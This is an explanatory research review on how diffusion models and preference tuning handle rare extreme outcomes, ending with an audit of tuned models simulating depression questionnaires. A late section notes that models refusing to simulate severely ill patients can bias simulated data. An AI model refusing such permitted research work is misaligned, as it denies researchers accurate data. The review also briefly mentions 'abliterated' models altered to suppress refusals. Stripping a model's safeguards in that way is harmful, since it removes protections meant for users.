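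The tail index, α, describes how fast a heavy tail shrinks. If the chance of exceeding x falls as x^(−α), then doubling x divides that chance by 2^α, so a smaller index means a heavier tail. The Cauchy distribution has an index of 1. The usual estimate is the Hill estimator, which Gupta and Deo (2026), in *An Extreme Value Perspective on Learning Stress Laws*, apply to the N observations above a threshold u:

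α = N / Σ log(xᵢ/u).

A return level is the size that events exceed once in a stated period on average, such as the 100-year flood. If a share p of observations exceed u and the tail follows a power law from there, the level exceeded once in every m observations is

u · (p · m)^(1/α).

Suppose that 5% of days have more than 20 mm of rain and that rainfall above this level follows a power law with a tail index of 3. A hundred years contain about 36,500 days, so the 100-year level is 20 × 1,825^(1/3), or 244 mm. With 10,000 days (27 years) of data, the index would be estimated from about 500 days above 20 mm and have a standard error of about 0.13, if the days are independent. Varying the index by two standard errors either way gives 100-year levels from about 200 to 310 mm. This range assumes that the power law holds beyond the wettest day in the data.

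### Starting from heavy-tailed noise

*Heavy-Tailed Diffusion Models* (Pandey, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) replaces the Gaussian noise with noise from a Student-t distribution. The distribution's parameter ν is also its tail index; the distribution is Cauchy at ν = 1 and approaches the Gaussian as ν grows. Each noise sample is a Gaussian vector divided by the square root of a random number that averages 1 but is occasionally close to zero, which makes the whole vector very large.

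Training remains almost the same. The software adds noise to a real example, and the network learns to recover the original with the smallest squared error. The researchers call their diffusion version t-EDM, after EDM, a standard Gaussian design, and their flow version t-Flow. Switching from EDM to t-EDM can require changing as few as two lines of code.

They tested both on the archive of a US weather forecasting model, using vertical wind speed and the total liquid water in a column of air. The table gives the results for t-EDM's one-hour-ahead forecasts. Tail mismatch is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of generated and real values in the tail. The spread ratio compares the spread of a set of forecasts with their error, and a value below 1 means the forecasts are overconfident.

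| Quantity and noise | Tail mismatch | Forecast error | Spread ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water, Gaussian | 0.715 | 4.473 | 0.203 |
| Water, ν = 3 | 0.419 | 4.526 | 0.255 |
| Water, ν = 5 | 0.665 | 4.361 | 0.305 |
| Wind, Gaussian | 0.345 | 0.664 | 0.865 |
| Wind, ν = 3 | 0.111 | 0.734 | 1.045 |
| Wind, ν = 5 | 0.323 | 0.674 | 0.901 |

The tail fit improved in every case, most at ν = 3. But ν = 3 also increased the average forecast error for both quantities, and the water forecasts remained badly overconfident. When generating weather without a starting state, t-EDM also matched the tails better than two stronger Gaussian baselines, one of which reshaped the data to look more Gaussian before training.

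Pandey and colleagues list two limitations. Each quantity may need its own ν, which is impractical to tune by hand when there are many quantities. Their tail measures also pool all the values in a weather map regardless of location, so a model could score well with extreme rain scattered across the map instead of gathered into storms.

The Lipschitz argument still applies to these models, but ν now sets the limit. A Lipschitz map cannot produce a tail heavier than that of its noise, so ν must be no larger than the data's tail index. With ν = 5 and data of index 3, the model would still produce too few of the largest events. If ν is too small, the network has to learn to shrink the noise. The choice of ν therefore acts as an assumption about events larger than any in the data. The published t-EDM procedure also requires ν above 2, which excludes data as heavy-tailed as the Cauchy sample.

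### Does heavy-tailed noise help in practice?

Cherkaoui, Halconruy and Ocello (2026), in *Do Heavy Tails Help Diffusion?*, argue that heavy-tailed noise can make the model harder to train. They split the total error into a starting error and a training error. The starting error arises because generation begins from pure noise, whereas the noised training data still contain a trace of the original data. In one standard Gaussian design, the noised data at time T are

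X_T = X₀ + √T · Z,

where X₀ is the original value and Z is Gaussian. X₀ never shrinks, so if it has a heavy tail, X_T has one too, but the generator starts without it. The bound on this mismatch falls only as 1/√T, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as long.

The heavy-tailed design they analyze, DLPM, uses Lévy-stable noise, not Student-t noise. Its starting error falls much faster, as e^(−cT). The researchers attribute this to the way DLPM shrinks the original data as it adds noise, not to the heavy tails. Gaussian designs can also shrink the data, as the widely used DDPM does.

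The bound on DLPM's training error grows in proportion to the number of steps, T, because small errors can add up along the chain. Suppose c = 1 and each step adds an error of 0.01. The sum e^(−T) + 0.01T is lowest at five steps, at about 0.057, and reaches 0.5 at 50 steps. The Gaussian bound does not grow with T in this way.

This comparison is suggestive, but it can't settle which design is better. The two bounds rest on different assumptions, and Cherkaoui and colleagues say the bounds can't be used to rank the actual errors. They also measure error by total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to any event. Even a small distance of 0.001 would allow a model to give zero probability to an event whose true probability is 0.1%.

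Their experiments are stronger evidence. They trained DLPM, t-EDM and three Gaussian models on several datasets, using about 20,000 to 25,000 examples from each numerical dataset. As a control, they ran the heavy-tailed samplers with the network's output set to zero, so that any tail came from the noise and the sampling procedure alone. On two artificial heavy-tailed datasets with 150 variables, the trained t-EDM had almost the same tail as this control. The Gaussian models reproduced exceedance rates about as well as the heavy-tailed models down to about 1 in 100, and better at rarer levels such as 1 in 10,000.

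A model that has learned almost nothing can therefore still have a good exceedance rate. For example, a model that starts from heavy-tailed noise may produce the right number of extreme days but put the rain in the wrong cities.

The heavy-tailed models did better on the sizes of US wildfires, a dataset with one variable. Both clearly improved on their controls with 25,000 training examples, which suggests that in higher dimensions they lack data rather than the ability to represent the tail. They did poorly on a set of images in which some categories were ten times as common as others, though this tests rare kinds of image, not extreme values. DDPM recovered 56% of the expected share of rare categories, compared with 11% for DLPM and 6% for t-EDM.

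These results don't directly contradict those of Pandey and colleagues, who worked with full weather maps. Cherkaoui and colleagues used small networks and a single final training run for each model. Heavy-tailed noise probably helps when there are enough data to learn how to transform it, but nobody has established how much is enough.

### Correcting the tail after training

In *Radial Tail Repair*, the same three researchers (Cherkaoui, Halconruy and Ocello, 2026) propose adjusting the trained model's output without changing the model. They describe each sample by its radius, or distance from the origin, and its direction. For rainfall in 150 cities, the radius reflects the overall size of the event and the direction reflects how the rain is divided among the cities.

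The method relies on extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, which researchers also use to forecast failures of language models. For a broad class of heavy-tailed data, the radius and direction become independent far enough from the centre, and the radius follows a power law. The method looks for a threshold u beyond which this independence seems to hold, testing cutoffs that keep between roughly 6% and 30% of the data. It then fits a power law to the real radii above the threshold and another to the generated radii. Finally, it changes each generated radius r above the threshold to

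u · (p_real/p_gen)^(1/α_real) · (r/u)^(α_gen/α_real),

where p_real and p_gen are the shares of real and generated samples beyond the threshold. The change phases in between u and 1.25u, and it applies only where it makes the radius larger.

Suppose the threshold is 20, 10% of both real and generated samples exceed it, and the tail index is 3 for the real data and 6 for the model. A generated sample with a radius of 40 moves to 80 because, under the fitted tails, generated samples exceed 40 as often as real ones exceed 80, about once in 640 samples. Samples below the threshold don't change.

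Each fit in the experiments used 5,000 real and 5,000 generated samples. On the artificial datasets, the Gaussian models were reasonably accurate down to exceedance rates of about 1 in 10,000 but produced too few events rarer than that. The correction substantially improved those rates. It also improved the tails for rainfall and barely changed a measure of overall difference from the real data. For wildfires, it made the largest fires too common because the power law did not fit that tail exactly.

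The method can't fix a wrong direction. If a model wrongly shows two cities flooding together, the correction enlarges both floods. It also can't turn an ordinary sample into an extreme one, so the share of samples above u stays the same even when the shares above higher levels change.

The proof also assumes that the generator's own tail follows a power law, but the method is meant to fix Gaussian diffusion models, and Tam and Dunson's theorem implies that their tails eventually fall faster than any power law. Stretching the radii by a fixed power makes such a tail heavier but doesn't turn it into a power law. The correction can still work over the range where the fitted curve is accurate, but its guarantee doesn't extend to arbitrarily large events.

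### Attaching a fitted tail

Gupta and Deo avoid the Lipschitz limit by generating the size of extremes outside the network. They keep the observations above a high threshold and train a generator only on their directions, which have a limited range. To produce an extreme event, they multiply a direction drawn from this generator by a radius drawn from a fitted power law. Below the threshold, they use the original data.

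They tested this on artificial data with ten variables and measured severity by the loss on an invented investment portfolio. They estimated CVaR, the average of the worst losses, from 1,000 observations, 100 of which were above the threshold. The median estimate was off by 3.2% for the worst 5% of outcomes and by 17.1% for the worst 0.1%. For the worst 0.1%, the true value was 18.7, and 95% of the estimates fell between 12.8 and 37.3. Even that range excludes variation from retraining the generator, because the researchers trained it only once.

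In a preliminary test with 20 variables, the CVaR error for the worst 5% was 6.7% when the threshold counted the top fifth of observations as extreme and 23.3% when it counted only the top tenth. A higher threshold is closer to the region where the theory holds, but it leaves fewer examples of directions.

This approach assumes that events larger than any in the data follow the same power law as the moderate extremes and have the same mix of directions. Gupta and Deo warn that it may fail if different mechanisms dominate at different sizes. If ordinary storms cause most heavy rain but hurricanes cause the worst floods, a tail fitted to ordinary storms could be wrong for hurricanes. Gupta and Deo also give a version for lighter tails, in which the radius depends on the direction, but have not yet tested it.

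It is also possible to steady a tail estimate without choosing a formula for the tail. Zhao, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Diachronic Sample Integration*, save copies of a model at intervals during training and pool their samples. The extremes that a model generates can change from one copy to the next, and pooling averages out some of this variation. They express the trajectory's contribution to the squared error, up to a scaling factor, as

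b² + σ²/K,

where b is the error common to all the copies, σ² is the variance between them, and K is the effective number of independent copies. Ten copies with unrelated errors count as ten, but ten with identical errors count as one.

They report much smaller tail errors than with a single copy, on both artificial data and high-frequency share trading data. But pooling doesn't change b. If each copy turns Gaussian noise into samples through a Lipschitz map, each has a light tail, and so does any finite mixture of them.

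## Does preference tuning remove rare outcomes?

Preference tuning can remove rare outcomes, but the standard objective does not penalise rarity itself. How often a tuned model produces an outcome depends on how often the starting model produced it and on how its score compares with the alternatives. In theory, a rare outcome that scores as well as the common ones keeps its share. A rare outcome can disappear if even a small majority of raters prefer something else, or if raters favour familiar wording. In practice, training can also miss the theoretical optimum and lose outcomes that the optimum would keep.

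### The optimum under a KL penalty

Written out as sums over all possible responses y, the objective of average reward minus a KL penalty is

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π_ref(y)].

Because r(y) equals β · log e^(r(y)/β), the two sums combine into one:

−β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / (π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β))].

The terms π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) don't add up to one, so they aren't yet probabilities. Dividing each by their total, Z, gives

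π*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

and turns the objective into β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). Z does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique optimum. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, reach the same formula by calculus.

Z cancels when we compare two responses:

π*(A) / π*(B) = [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] · e^((r_A − r_B)/β).

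Suppose 1% of the patients a model describes die, the rest recover, and all responses with the same outcome have the same score. The table shows the share of deaths after ideal tuning.

| Score of deaths relative to recoveries | β = 1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point higher | 2.7% | 60% | 99.6% |
| Equal | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 0.5 points lower | 0.61% | 0.083% | 0.007% |
| 1 point lower | 0.37% | 0.007% | 0.00005% |

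If all outcomes score equally, tuning leaves the starting distribution unchanged at any β. At β = 0.2, scoring stories with a death one point lower than the others reduces deaths to about 0.007%, while scoring them one point higher makes death the usual outcome. Tuning could therefore overrepresent severe events if raters preferred tragic stories because they found them more gripping.

In practice, responses that show the same outcome get different scores. Tuning multiplies the outcome's share by the average of e^(r/β) over the starting model's responses that show it, divided by Z. Suppose half of the death records score the same as recoveries and half score one point lower. At β = 0.2, the share of deaths then falls only by about half, to 0.5%, and nearly all the remaining deaths come from the higher-scoring half. An outcome almost disappears only if raters give low scores to nearly every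 way of depicting it.

### Small majorities

Raters often disagree about which response is better. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, worked out what happens to the minority's choice. If a share p of raters prefers one of two responses, the Bradley–Terry model sets the gap between the two responses' scores at log [p/(1 − p)]. Putting this gap into the formula for the optimum raises the raters' odds, p/(1 − p), to the power 1/β.

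With a 60/40 preference split, the odds are 1.5 to 1. At β = 0.1 they become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so two responses that started equally likely end up at about 98% and 2%. An 80/20 split becomes 99.9999% and 0.0001%. If the less popular response in the 60/40 case had started at 1%, it would fall to about 0.018%.

According to Slocum and colleagues, developers usually choose β between 0.01 and 0.1. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) used 0.01 for an image generator and 0.02 for an image editor. How strongly tuning sharpens a model depends on the ratio of the score gap to β, so these values can't be compared directly unless the scale of the scores is known. For example, doubling both β and every score leaves the optimum unchanged.

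At β = 1 and equal starting odds, the optimum would reproduce the raters' 60/40 split. That may be a sensible target for a question about politics, but it would be wrong for a simulation, because the share of raters who prefer a record in which the patient dies is unrelated to the share of patients who die. Sharpening can also be useful when raters disagree because of random error, since amplifying the majority then works like taking a vote. Random error apparently explains much of the disagreement in a dataset Slocum and colleagues trained on, where raters disagreed 37% of the time.

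### Typicality bias

Raters may also prefer familiar text regardless of what it depicts. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and argue that it is a fundamental cause of mode collapse. They draw on psychological findings that people tend to like what they have seen before and tend to judge easily processed text to be truer and better. They use the base model's probability for a response as a measure of its familiarity and write the reward as

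r(y) = r_true(y) + α · log π_ref(y) + noise,

where r_true is the response's real usefulness, α is the strength of the bias, and the noise depends only on the prompt. The noise cancels in the optimum, which becomes

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · e^(r_true(y)/β).

Rarity now counts against a response because it is part of the reward. If α equals β, the exponent on the starting probability is 2. With two equally useful responses that start at 1% and 99%, squaring and rescaling the probabilities leaves the rarer one at about 0.01%, even if no rater objects to its content. As Skobelev and colleagues point out, collecting more comparisons would not remove this bias, because a reward model that predicts the raters' choices perfectly would still reproduce it.

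The exponent applies to each response separately, so typicality bias removes severe outcomes only to the extent that their individual descriptions are less probable than those of ordinary outcomes. Suppose deaths make up 1% of records, split evenly among 10 texts, and recoveries make up 99%, split evenly among 990. Every text then has a probability of 0.1%, and squaring the probabilities leaves the share of deaths at 1%. If the recoveries instead fill only 10 texts, each has a probability of 9.9%, and squaring cuts the share of deaths to 0.01%.

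To measure the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and tested whether the more probable response got the higher helpfulness rating. They measured probability with two large base models and estimated α at 0.57 and 0.65, each with a standard error of 0.07. A response one standard deviation more typical than the other was rated more helpful about 59% of the time. In a broader check on four preference datasets, the preferred response was the more probable one in 54% to 62% of pairs. That check is weaker because it did not hold correctness equal and some of the judgements came from GPT-4 instead of people.

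The bias seems to be real, but we can't put these estimates of α directly into the exponent. Zhang and colleagues fitted them to the average log probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log probability of the whole response. For a 100-token response, an α of 0.57 on the average is equivalent to 0.0057 on the total. At β = 0.1, the uncorrected figure gives an exponent of 6.7, which would nearly eliminate the 1% response in the two-response example. The corrected exponent is 1.06, which would reduce that response only to about 0.77%. At β = 0.01, the corrected exponent is 1.57 and the response would fall to 0.07%. The measured bias could therefore matter a great deal when β is very small or responses are very short, but we can't conclude from it that typicality bias is the main cause of lost diversity in ordinary chat models.

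### Which training stage reduces diversity?

In early experiments, Kirk and colleagues (2024) found that reinforcement learning from human feedback made a model's outputs less varied, both among answers to the same prompt and between answers to different prompts. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) examined the stages of training separately. They used Olmo 3, an open family of language models whose developers released a copy of the model after each stage. They compared 13 versions, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks.

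The Think models are meant to reason at length before answering, while the Instruct models answer directly. Both went through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The six RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers to every prompt and measured diversity as the average difference in meaning between pairs of answers. The changes below are in percentage points of the base model's diversity.

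| Models | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

In both full recipes, the models lost most of their diversity in supervised fine-tuning, before any preference tuning. The Think models learned from 2.3 million worked answers that came from only two other models. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the large drop in diversity to this narrow source, since a model that accurately imitates two similar models will have little variety. Their explanation fits a finding by Skobelev and colleagues later the same year that supervised fitting moves a model towards the diversity of its data.

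Preference tuning still reduced diversity where some remained. DPO removed 23 points from the Instruct models, more than a third of what they had kept. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of DPO, because the two recipes used different preference data and the Instruct models started from the fine-tuned Think model. Their 38-point loss is the net loss after training on broader data had restored some of the variety.

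Some of the lost diversity consisted of wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues remeasured diversity among correct answers only, on six tasks with checkable answers. On a test of detailed instruction-following, 83% of the loss remained, so most of it was a loss of variety among correct answers. On mathematics, 57% to 64% remained, and on one of the two programming tests, less than 10% did. The RL-Zero models kept their variety but were much less accurate, solving 50% to 61% of the school mathematics problems in one test set, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct.

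Preference tuning can make a model's answers more alike in meaning without making their wording less varied. The base model's 16 answers contained the equivalent of about 3.4 distinct answers, compared with about 1.8 for the tuned models, but the tuned models' wording was at least as varied. In story writing, the tuned models beat the base model in over 97% of comparisons even though their stories were much more alike, so a developer who looked only at quality scores would miss the loss of variety.

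Other comparisons are more anecdotal. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked a tuned Llama model to invent random people, and it named more than 10% of them Astrid. Slocum and colleagues asked a DPO-tuned model for stories about a doctor and a relative, and it kept reusing the same name for the doctor and the same family relationship.

### Does maximising reward cause collapse by itself?

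Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the cause of collapse lies deeper than the data or the KL penalty. Under idealised gradient ascent on average reward alone, they show that the odds between outcomes i and j change at the rate

d/dt log (pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ,

where p is an outcome's current probability and a is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the current average. An outcome's own probability multiplies its update, so of two equally good outcomes the more common one pulls ahead.

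Suppose a model gives a good answer 50% of the time, a different but equally good answer 10% of the time, and a bad answer 40% of the time. Good answers get a reward of 1 and bad ones get 0, so the average reward is 0.6 and each good answer has an advantage of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Each answer's update is its probability times its advantage, which is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 for the common good answer and 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 for the rare one. The rare answer therefore becomes less likely relative to the common one, even though both get the same reward.

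This drift is weaker than the paper's description of exponential growth suggests. In the example, a good answer's advantage always equals the probability of the bad answer, so the drift slows as training removes bad answers. If every answer earned the same reward, all advantages would be zero and exact gradient ascent would change nothing, though random sampling could still shift the probabilities, much as it does when models train on one another's output. The theorem does establish that maximising average reward does not protect a rare good outcome. Lanchantin and colleagues similarly point out that if several responses tie for the highest reward, putting all the probability on one of them is as good a solution as any other.

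Developers also use a KL penalty, which changes the optimum. Juneja and colleagues prove that, with the penalty, every response the starting model could produce keeps a probability above zero, and they conclude that the model can't collapse. The proof is correct, but the guarantee is very weak because the probability can still be tiny, like the 0.0001% in the 80/20 example. For harmful outputs, the guarantee is unwelcome because it means that even ideal tuning never eliminates them. At β = 0.2, a harmful reply that starts at 1% and scores two points below the alternative would still appear about once in 2.2 million responses.

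Sinha and colleagues accept that a KL penalty opposes the drift but say that it needs careful tuning. GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show that even the optimal tuned distribution tends to be concentrated under common settings, such as a small β or equal rewards for all correct answers. This holds for both the reverse and the forward KL. With the reverse KL, a small β magnifies the effect of small differences in reward, and equal rewards preserve any imbalance between correct answers in the starting model. If that model gives one correct answer 100 times as often as another, the optimal tuned model does too.

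Much of the disagreement about whether a KL penalty causes or prevents collapse comes from different aims. Preserving the starting model's odds is right if its frequencies are correct and the aim is to keep them, but it is a failure if the aim is to find many good solutions.

A real network may also be unable to represent the optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses tasks in which a response is either valid or invalid. Suppose half of the starting model's answers are valid and training can produce only two models. One keeps the full variety of valid answers but still gives invalid answers 5% of the time. The other always gives the same valid answer, which the starting model gave 1% of the time.

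| | Average reward | KL from starting model | Objective at β = 0.1 | Objective at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied, 5% invalid | 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.90 | 0.945 |
| One valid answer | 1 | 4.61 | 0.54 | 0.954 |

At β = 0.1 the varied model scores much better than the model with a single answer, but at β = 0.01 the single-answer model scores better. Both values are within the usual range. The ideal solution would keep all the valid answers in their original proportions and drop only the invalid ones, but this network can't reach it. The paper presents the mechanism as a qualitative prediction and doesn't estimate how often real training goes wrong in this way.

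Training can also fail more dramatically, leaving a model that ranks severe outcomes almost perfectly but cannot describe them. *ECHO* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2026) trained models on sets of four driving decisions ranked by the severity of their physical consequences. One model picked the best decision in 99.5% of unseen sets but mostly repeated a meaningless token when it generated text. Two others cycled through forms of "collision" or "crash". In all, 14 of the 17 base models collapsed. The loss depended only on differences between scores, so it barely changed when the probabilities of good and bad responses fell together. Models trained with standard DPO did not collapse in these experiments, even with three times the usual amount of training, so the results are a warning about some ranking losses, not about preference tuning in general.

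The Olmo 3 results are evidence against the strongest form of the claim by Sinha and colleagues. The RL-Zero models had no KL penalty, yet kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average. The drift that Sinha and colleagues describe may have been too slow to reduce diversity much over that amount of training. On the school mathematics problems, however, reinforcement learning reduced the Instruct model's diversity by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's.

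### Objectives that preserve diversity

The KL penalty does two jobs, because it equals the cross-entropy between the tuned and starting models minus the tuned model's own entropy. Cross-entropy penalises responses that the starting model would rarely write, while entropy measures how spread out the tuned model's responses are. Slocum and colleagues gave the two separate weights in a method they call Soft Preference Learning. With λ as the weight on entropy and β as the weight on fidelity to the starting model, the optimum becomes

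π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/λ) · e^(r(y)/λ).

Setting λ equal to β gives the ordinary optimum, and a larger λ flattens that distribution. The flattening works like raising the temperature, but on whole responses instead of one token at a time, so the responses keep the same order from most to least probable.

They compared this method with DPO on Mistral-7B, a small open language model. Their method increased diversity with less loss of quality than DPO sampled at a higher temperature, which soon produced broken text. The model trained with their method also solved more hard mathematics problems when given several attempts, and its confidence matched its accuracy more closely on multiple-choice questions. Quality declined when λ was very large.

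The method doesn't restore correct frequencies, though. With β = 0.2 and λ = 0.4, if the outcome that starts at 1% scores one point below the alternative, its share after tuning is 0.8%, close to the starting value, instead of the 0.007% that the ordinary KL penalty would give. But if the scores are equal, its share rises to 9%, whereas the ordinary penalty would have left it at 1%, and a simulation would then show nine times too many deaths. Flattening also raises the probability of harmful outputs that the reward had made rare.

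Sinha and colleagues instead propose dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability. This cancels the factor that favored common outcomes, and the probabilities settle in proportion to the rewards. They applied this to GRPO, a widely used method that samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. On a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions, ordinary GRPO settled on one region, while the modified version found all four. The modified version's distance from the target distribution was 0.003, compared with 0.028 for ordinary GRPO. On a four-dimensional grid the advantage was much smaller, with distances of 0.00037 and 0.00052. They also report less collapse in reasoning and molecule design, with performance at least as good as before.

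In practice the software estimates an outcome's probability from its share of the sampled group, which limits the correction for very rare outcomes. An outcome with a probability of 0.1% appears in 1.6% of groups of 16. It gets a boosted reward in those groups and no reward in the rest, so on average it receives about 1.6% of the credit that an equally good common outcome gets. The target, which makes probabilities proportional to rewards, is also unsuitable for simulation, because the real frequency of deaths doesn't affect how often they appear, and a grim outcome with a low reward stays rare.

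Lanchantin and colleagues keep the DPO loss but change the pairs it compares. Their method samples many responses, then picks the most unusual of the good ones as preferred and the most ordinary of the bad ones as rejected. Names, birthplaces and occupations in the test with invented people were up to 45.6% more varied on average than after ordinary DPO, without a loss of quality. Diversity in a story task rose by 74.6%.

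Other proposals choose a new target distribution. GX-Chen and colleagues propose an objective meant to cover all high-reward answers evenly, and report gains in quality and diversity for language models and for models that design molecules. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) trains a model to match a distribution derived from the rewards, arguing that a simple entropy bonus doesn't help once a model assigns high probability to a poor solution. In Sinha and colleagues' grid test, ordinary GRPO collapsed despite having such a bonus, which supports that argument.

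These methods are all designed to increase variety among good answers, which helps with writing stories or searching for new molecules, but none is designed to make an event appear as often as it does in reality. Some developers instead prompt the tuned model, without changing it, to state a range of answers with their probabilities.

### Severe content can disappear without a loss of diversity

Most of this evidence concerns diversity, and a diversity score can stay almost the same when every severe outcome disappears. Suppose that 1% of simulated patients die, and that the average difference is 0.3 between two records with the same outcome and 0.6 between a death and a recovery. Removing all the deaths lowers the average difference between records from 0.306 to 0.300. This 2% drop is much smaller than the losses of more than 60% in the Olmo 3 models. With 16 samples for each prompt, as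 in that study, a 1% outcome would be missing from 85% of the sets even before tuning.

Diversity can also collapse while severe outcomes remain as frequent as before. If a model reuses the same three stories about illness, the patient could still die in one of every hundred stories it generates. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge a version of this limitation, saying that their scores show when a distribution narrows but not which perspectives it has lost.

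Slocum and colleagues' examples hint at a change in content. In one story from the DPO model, the doctor's father makes a miraculous recovery, while both stories from their own method involve a grave illness that is left unresolved. But these are four short stories chosen as illustrations, and the researchers counted features such as names and genders, not outcomes. Testing whether tuning removes severe content requires counting severe cases before and after tuning and comparing both counts with a known real frequency.

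## Do language models leave severe cases out when they simulate people?

When tuned language models answer questionnaires as simulated people, they often leave out the most severe cases, but the evidence so far does not show that preference tuning causes this. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (Keough, 2026) provides the most direct count, comparing simulated psychiatric patients with US survey data.

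### An audit of simulated psychiatric patients

Keough used the PHQ-8, a questionnaire about eight symptoms of depression, including low mood, poor sleep and fatigue. Each answer scores from 0 to 3, so totals run from 0 to 24. A total of 10 is the usual threshold for moderate depression, and the severe range starts at 20.

The audit covered GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-3-Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-4.7, the kind of inexpensive models a company might use to simulate patients in bulk. Keough built 120 profiles by combining five racial groups, four gender identities, three income levels and two relationship statuses. Each profile had two versions, a clinician's description and a first-person one, and each model answered each version 30 times, for a total of 28,800 responses.

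The real figures come from NHANES, a US government health survey, for 2005 to 2018. NHANES doesn't record gender identity, so the main comparison uses only the 14,400 responses for cisgender profiles.

| PHQ-8 score | US adults | Simulated cisgender patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 2.98 | 6.99 |
| Most common | 0 | 8 |
| 0 to 4 | 77.1% | 26.6% |
| 5 to 9 | 15.4% | 55.3% |
| 10 or more | 7.5% | 18.2% |
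| 20 or more | 0.6% | 0% |

At a threshold of 10, the models produced 2.4 times as many patients as they should have, but at 20 they produced none. At the real rate of 0.6%, about 86 of the 14,400 responses would have shown severe depression. Chance can't explain the difference. With 95% confidence, the average probability of a severe case under these prompts is below about 0.02%, a thirtieth of the real rate. The true shortfall is probably larger, because a third of the profiles describe people on low incomes, who are depressed more often than average.

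A model can overestimate the average score and still omit severe cases because the two depend on different answers. A patient who scores 1 on every item has a total of 8, the most common simulated score. A total of 20 requires the top answer on at least four of the eight items, and the models gave that answer for only 0.92% of items, compared with 3.93% among US adults. They also gave the bottom answer less than half as often as real people did, which raised the average. Replacing every severely depressed adult with an average one would lower the population's mean score by only about 0.1 points, far less than the 4 points the models added.

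Ordinary checks could miss the absence of severe cases. Scores from GLM-4.7 and Gemini-3-Flash had standard deviations within about 5% of the real population's, yet neither model produced a severely depressed cisgender patient. Individual cases also looked plausible: 97.3% of the simulated patients who scored 10 or more met a standard diagnostic rule that requires a marked level of low mood or loss of interest. A reviewer who applied this rule to one case at a time could not notice that severe cases were missing.

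Sixteen responses for transgender profiles reached the severe range, fourteen of them from GLM-4.7, which shows that the answer format allows severe totals. No national survey gives a real rate for transgender adults, so nobody can tell whether sixteen is too many or too few.

### Why the audit doesn't identify the cause

The prompt told the models to base their answers on "the statistical likelihood of symptoms" for each demographic group. If this amounts to a request for typical patients, it would lead the models to leave out severe cases, but it wouldn't explain why the average was so high, because the typical US adult scores between 0 and 2.

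The profiles also contain too little information to distinguish a severely ill person from a healthy one. Keough warns that the design can't support comparisons of variance with the real population, because repeated answers to one fixed profile don't represent different individuals. The same objection partly applies to the missing severe cases, since they are part of the missing variation. The count is still a good reason for caution when generating patients with similar prompts, but it is weaker evidence about what the models would produce if asked for a random sample of adults.

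The prompt describes a clinical screening, so the models may also have simulated people who were already seeking care. Keough estimates that this could account for about half of the excess in the average score. But it would make the absence of severe cases harder to explain, because severe cases are more common in clinics. In one primary-care sample that Keough cites, 6.6% of patients scored 15 or more, and those patients averaged 18.5.

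Keough tested four tuned chat models and no base models. The severe cases could have disappeared because of the pretraining data, supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning (through typicality bias, for example) or a general tendency to answer near the middle of a numerical scale. Keough says a proper test would need to compare tuned models with base models and use a prompt that asks for many distinct individuals.

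### Refusals can remove severe cases

If a model refuses to describe severely ill patients, those patients will be missing from the data even if the model would otherwise give them the right probability. Keough avoided one likely trigger for refusals by leaving out the ninth item of the PHQ-9, which asks about thoughts of death or self-harm. This omission doesn't explain the missing severe scores, because the real scores cover the same eight items, but it means the audit did not test whether models leave out suicidal patients.

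Keough's software also repeated a request, up to twice, when a reply contained a refusal, had the wrong format or lacked one of the questionnaires. Keough argues that this can't have selectively discarded high scores, because the software didn't use the scores to decide which requests to repeat. That argument fails if a model is more likely to refuse when the patient is severely ill. Suppose that 1% of simulated patients would be severe, and that the model refuses to simulate nine in ten of them but never refuses otherwise. Repeating the refused requests would cut the share of severe patients to about 0.1%, even though the model refused fewer than 1% of first requests.

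Refusals are not the main explanation for the missing severe cases in this audit. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-3-Flash returned usable responses to all 7,200 requests for first-person profiles. Half of those responses were for cisgender profiles. At the real rate, about 22 of them would have been severe, but none was. GLM-4.7 is harder to judge because 21% of its requests for these profiles ended in an error.

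*Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) compared ordinary models with "abliterated" versions, which are altered to suppress refusals. With abliteration, the ratio of variance in simulated survey answers to variance in real ones rose from 0.85 to 0.90 for gpt-oss but fell from 0.67 to 0.45 for Gemma3, so suppressing refusals doesn't reliably restore variety.

### Missing extremes in other surveys

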